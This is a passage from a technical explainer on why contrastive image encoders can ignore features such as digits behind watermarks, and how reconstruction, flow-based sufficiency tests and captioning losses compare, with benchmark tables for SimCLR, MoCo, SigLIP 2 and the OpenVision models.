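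The gains were smaller on ordinary photographs. With the full set of augmentations, predictive contrastive learning reached 71.0% on ImageNet, compared with 71.1% for MoCo. With cropping only, it reached 64.1%, compared with 59.0% for MoCo. The added loss therefore partly made up for missing augmentations that block shortcuts, but did not improve accuracy when those augmentations were already in place. On a dataset of faces, it raised accuracy in estimating age group from 44.5% to 50.0% and gender from 78.6% to 87.2%, while accuracy on ethnicity fell from 61.9% to 61.2%.

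These comparisons used frozen encoders. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network with labels, the gap on digits almost closed, with MoCo at 92.7% and the combined method at 93.3%. A user with enough labels can train the encoder to represent the missing feature afterwards.

Robinson and colleagues cite the first version of this work and say that adding an autoencoder harmed some features but prevented the suppression of others. The table supports this. The plain autoencoder lowered the score on backgrounds by 5.6 points, but inpainting lowered it by only 2. Much of the harm therefore depended on the prediction task.

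### Why a wider embedding does not help

Li and colleagues also show mathematically why a network can keep ignoring a feature even when its embedding has room for it. Starting from the best encoder with only a few outputs, adding zeros to the embeddings as extra coordinates leaves all their dot products unchanged, and therefore the loss too. The gradient on each embedding is a weighted sum of embeddings, which are all zero in the new coordinates, so the gradient never points into the unused space.

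The padded encoder can also get close to the lowest possible loss, because the best attainable loss hardly improves beyond about 200 dimensions. In the experiments, widening SimCLR's features from 512 to 1,024 dimensions left digit accuracy at about 16%.

However, training may not stop where the gradient is zero. On the globe, a small displacement from the equator would tend to grow, and the randomness of training could cause one. The analysis also assumes that the embeddings can move independently, whereas a real network moves them all by changing shared weights. The analysis therefore explains why extra width may go unused but does not prove that it will.

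### Testing whether an encoding is sufficient

A network can also predict the distribution of the other view instead of a single reconstruction. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a training objective. Let X and Y be two views of an image, and let f be the encoder. If f(Y) is sufficient, the distribution of X given f(Y) is the same as its distribution given all of Y, and the method tests whether these two distributions match.

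The test borrows from rectified flow, a technique for generating images. To move samples from one distribution to another, a network learns the average direction of travel at each point. Draw X from the first distribution and X′ independently from the second. At the midpoint between them, the best prediction of the direction is

$$v_{1/2}(m)=\mathbb{E}\left[X'-X\;\middle|\;\tfrac{X+X'}{2}=m\right]$$

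If the distributions are identical, swapping X and X′ leaves the midpoint unchanged but reverses the direction. Both orders are equally likely, so the average direction at each midpoint is zero. The team also proved the converse: if the average direction is zero at every midpoint, the distributions are identical.

A coin flip illustrates this, although the method is designed for continuous values. Suppose X and X′ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A midpoint of 0.5 comes equally often from moving up from 0 to 1 and from moving down from 1 to 0, so the average direction there is 0. If X′ is instead 1 with probability 0.8, the upward move has probability 0.4 and the downward move 0.1. The average direction at 0.5 is then (0.4 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.6, and this nonzero value shows that X and X′ have different distributions.

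To test an encoder, the method compares the distribution of X given all of Y with its distribution given only f(Y). It draws two independent pairs, (X, Y) and (X′, Y′), and trains the encoder together with a network u that predicts the direction:

$$\mathcal{L}=\int_0^1\!\omega(t)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert u_t(X_t,f(Y),Y)\rVert^2dt+\int_0^1\!\mathbb{E}\lVert X'-X-u_t(X_t,f(Y'),Y)\rVert^2dt$$

X_t is a point on the line between X and X′, with t = 0.5 at the midpoint. The second term trains u to give the correct directions. The first term pushes those directions towards zero near the midpoint, where the weight ω is concentrated. The encoder can reduce this first term by keeping more of what Y reveals about X. Copying all of Y would also satisfy the test, so the team made the encoding much smaller than the image.

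A random watermark alone is not sufficient in this sense, because it contains no information about the rest of the other view. But with a finite training set, a large enough network could memorise which photograph goes with each watermark. Prediction losses have the same weakness, although the networks in the following experiment were probably too small and trained too briefly to memorise these pairings.

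### The watermark experiment

Wang and colleagues gave each image its own watermark, a fixed block of random colours in the top left corner that covered about a ninth of the picture. They compared their method with SimCLR and with a masked autoencoder, which hides 75% of an image's patches and learns to fill them in. Their method and SimCLR used the same small encoder, with three convolutional layers and one linear layer, and trained for 5,000 steps. The masked autoencoder used a small Transformer. The table shows linear-probe accuracy with and without watermarks.

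| Method | STL-10, clean | STL-10, watermarked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 70.23% | 10.00% | 15.28% | 0.10% |
| Masked autoencoder | 55.49% | 56.14% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Zero-flow encoder | 49.80% | 52.21% | 6.19% | 7.01% |

With the watermarks, SimCLR's accuracy fell to chance on both datasets (STL-10 has ten classes and ImageNet 1,000). The accuracy of the other two methods changed by less than three points. In a separate run on watermarked CIFAR-10 images, SimCLR's training loss dropped quickly to almost zero, the same warning sign seen when MoCo matched images by their batch statistics.

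SimCLR's two scores exactly equal chance, as they would if the probe gave every image the same label, so some of the fall could come from a failure in training the probe. But a second measurement suggests that the encoder had lost the underlying image. The team trained decoders to rebuild ImageNet images from the encodings, and SimCLR's mean squared error rose from 0.0239 without watermarks to 0.0600 with them. Its reconstructions showed little besides the watermark. The zero-flow encoder's error stayed at about 0.016.

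The zero-flow encoder's reconstructions contained the watermark as well as the picture, as one would expect from an objective that rewards encoding everything the two views share. A masked autoencoder's objective gives less reward for encoding such a watermark, because the watermark's random pixels don't help to predict the hidden parts of the image.

The more robust encoders were less accurate on clean images. On STL-10, SimCLR beat the masked autoencoder by almost 15 points and the zero-flow encoder by 20. On ImageNet, its accuracy was nearly twice the masked autoencoder's and about two and a half times the zero-flow encoder's. The gap may not be the same size in larger systems, since the encoders were tiny, training was short, and the only augmentations were mild crops and horizontal flips. Training omitted SimCLR's usual colour distortion, but that would probably not have hidden a patch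 with such a distinctive pattern.

The new method also requires training a second network for the directions. The team acknowledges that its loss tests the directions only at sampled points, a shortcut that works in these experiments but is not fully justified.

### The case against reconstruction

Defenders of contrastive learning can point out that it is partly meant to discard information. A classifier does not need the exact position of every leaf, and an encoder that has to record such details has less room for the rest. When Li and colleagues trained on inpainting alone, ImageNet accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 71.1% for MoCo. They accept the general point, noting that the raw image already contains all the information. In their method, the contrastive loss is meant to organise that information so that a simple classifier can use it.

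A pixel loss also favours some features over others. Encoding a detail reduces the loss more if the detail changes more pixels or changes them more strongly. Suppose the sky fills half of each picture, and its brightness varies between pictures with a variance of 0.04. Encoding the brightness lowers the mean squared error by 0.02. Encoding a traffic light that covers a thousandth of the picture and varies with a variance of 0.1 lowers the error by only 0.0001, which is 200 times less, even if the light's colour is all a driver needs to know.

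A pixel loss can suppress a feature much as a contrastive loss does if the encoder has too few outputs. A linear autoencoder keeps the directions in which its inputs vary most. In the earlier example from Xue and colleagues, the variance was 0.64 for the class feature, 1 for the subclass, and 0.72 for each of two backgrounds. A linear autoencoder with three outputs would drop the class feature, which distinguishes dogs from cats. It could keep all four features if it had a fourth output.

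Reconstruction does have an advantage here, because features missing from the representation still contribute to the loss, so adding capacity can recover them. If a watermark has driven a contrastive loss to zero, using extra capacity to learn the missing features cannot lower the loss further.

### Predicting captions

Image-text models can predict words instead of pixels. A captioning decoder receives the image encoder's output and predicts the caption one word at a time. Suppose a caption mentions a tin that is equally likely to be any of four colours. If the encoder's output omits the colour, the decoder's average loss on that word is at least ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. A contrastive loss rewards encoding the colour only if the batch contains a similar caption with a different colour.

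Captioning does not reward encoding details that captions leave out, such as a wall behind a dog. It also gives little reward for encoding details that a decoder can guess from the other words. For example, "grass" is easy to predict after "the horse eats the" without looking at the picture.

*OpenVision* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of adding a captioning loss. Its encoders learned from both a contrastive loss and a captioning decoder. Removing the decoder and keeping only the contrastive loss lowered scores on most tests in which a language model answers questions about images. Replacing the machine-written captions with the original web captions caused a similar drop, so the effect of a captioning loss also depends on what the captions contain.

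*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds several objectives to SigLIP, a model that learns to classify each image-text pair as matching or not. From the start of training, a decoder predicts captions, the coordinates of described objects, and descriptions of marked regions. The decoder's loss has the same weight as the matching loss. For the last 20% of training, the image encoder also learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, called the teacher. In one task, the encoder receives only part of the image, while the teacher receives all of it. In the other, half of the image patches are hidden from the encoder, and it predicts the teacher's features for them.

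The next table compares the 400-million-parameter versions of the old and new models at the same image resolution.

| Test | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy without task-specific training | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Outlining objects (PASCAL, overlap score) | 72.0 | 77.1 |
| Estimating depth (NYUv2, error) | 0.576 | 0.493 |
| Locating a described object (RefCOCO) | 64.7% | 86.4% |

Classification hardly changed, while object location improved by 22 points. The training data changed too, so the new objectives may not explain all of the gains. But a comparison of somewhat smaller models supports the team's explanation that the decoder improved object location. A model trained only on captioning scored 60.6%, below CLIP's 65.2%. LocCa, which introduced the decoder tasks that SigLIP 2 uses, scored 88.3%, slightly above SigLIP 2's 86.0%. Predicting ordinary captions was therefore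 not enough, and the gain probably came from training the model to predict where things are.

These additions do not protect every detail. The decoder receives the separate patch vectors before the model pools them into the single vector used for search, so its loss does not directly reward keeping details in that single vector. The masked task's targets are the teacher's features, not pixels, so it does not train the encoder to capture anything the teacher has already dropped.

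### Dropping the contrastive loss

In *OpenVision 2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the text encoder and the contrastive loss, leaving only captioning. They also hid about two-thirds of the image's patch vectors from the decoder during training. To compare the old and new encoders, they connected each to the same kind of language model and asked it questions about images. The table shows results for encoders with 304 million parameters, using 336-pixel images.

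| Test | OpenVision | OpenVision 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in photographs (TextVQA) | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| Recognising text (OCRBench, out of 1,000) | 547 | 537 |
| Questions about charts (ChartQA) | 68.0 | 62.3 |
| General questions (SEED) | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| Questions about scenes (GQA) | 64.4 | 64.6 |

Most scores barely changed. The drop on charts may not hold in general, because a larger pair of encoders scored 63.1 and 63.4. At the smaller size, with 224-pixel images, training time fell from 83 hours to 57.

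Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose image encoders don't need contrastive training. Their results support this for encoders that feed a language model, a use that closely resembles captioning. The results don't support it for searching a large image collection by comparing embeddings, because OpenVision 2 has no text encoder to embed the query.

The two models also differed in more than the loss. The new one used improved captions and hid some patches from its decoder. In a separate test, giving the decoder 35% of the patches instead of all of them raised the TextVQA score from 53.8 to 56.9, and replacing web captions with machine-written ones raised it from 51.8 to 56.9. Both gains are larger than the differences between the two models on TextVQA.

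The next version restored the contrastive loss. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVision 3*, trained one encoder on matching, captioning and image reconstruction together:

$$\mathcal{L}=0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}$$

The encoder's input comes from a frozen autoencoder that already preserves fine detail, and the reconstruction loss trains the encoder to keep that detail. Its reconstructions of ImageNet images had an rFID of 0.187 (lower is better), close to the 0.176 of the frozen autoencoder alone. A decoder attached to a standard CLIP encoder scored 1.06. The new encoder's advantage over CLIP in pixel accuracy corresponds to roughly a twentyfold reduction in squared error.

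The added detail did not reduce understanding on the reported tests. When connected to a language model, the encoder scored 63.3 on SEED and 59.2 on GQA, compared with 61.2 and 58.1 for CLIP. The two encoders learned from different data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues also report that training only on reconstruction improved the match between images and text, and that training only on matching and captioning improved reconstruction. Training for one goal can therefore help with the other when the encoder has enough capacity for both.

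### Methods without negatives

Methods without negatives, such as BYOL, still reward agreement between views, and random bits shared by both views harmed BYOL. On images of digits over photographs, BYOL's accuracy was 49.0% for the background and only 15.5% for the digit, almost the same as MoCo's.

VICReg, a method from 2021, prevents collapse without negatives. Its loss has a term that pulls the two views together, one that keeps every coordinate of the embedding varying between images, and one that discourages correlation between coordinates. An encoder can satisfy all three using only a watermark. Suppose the watermark is a random 20-bit code, written as 20 numbers that are each +1 or −1, and each coordinate of the embedding is the product of a different subset of them. Both views carry the same code, so their embeddings match. Each product is +1 half the time, so it varies as much as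 the loss requires. Multiplying two different products gives another product with an average of zero, so the coordinates are uncorrelated. There are more than a million such products, enough to fill any embedding in ordinary use. Over the whole population of images, VICReg's loss is then at its minimum even though the encoder ignores the photograph.

LeJEPA, from 2025, replaces the last two conditions with a stricter one. It pushes the embeddings towards a multidimensional bell curve with the same spread in every direction, while the views of an image still have to agree. An encoder could meet this condition using only the patches from the watermark experiment. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels in three colours contains 300 independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. A standard formula turns each number into a value from a bell curve, which gives embeddings of up to 300 dimensions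 with exactly the required distribution. If the patch survives in both views, their embeddings agree perfectly.

The losses permit these constructions, but training may not find them. The patch encoder only has to copy a corner of the image and rescale it, so it is at least a simple function for a network to learn.
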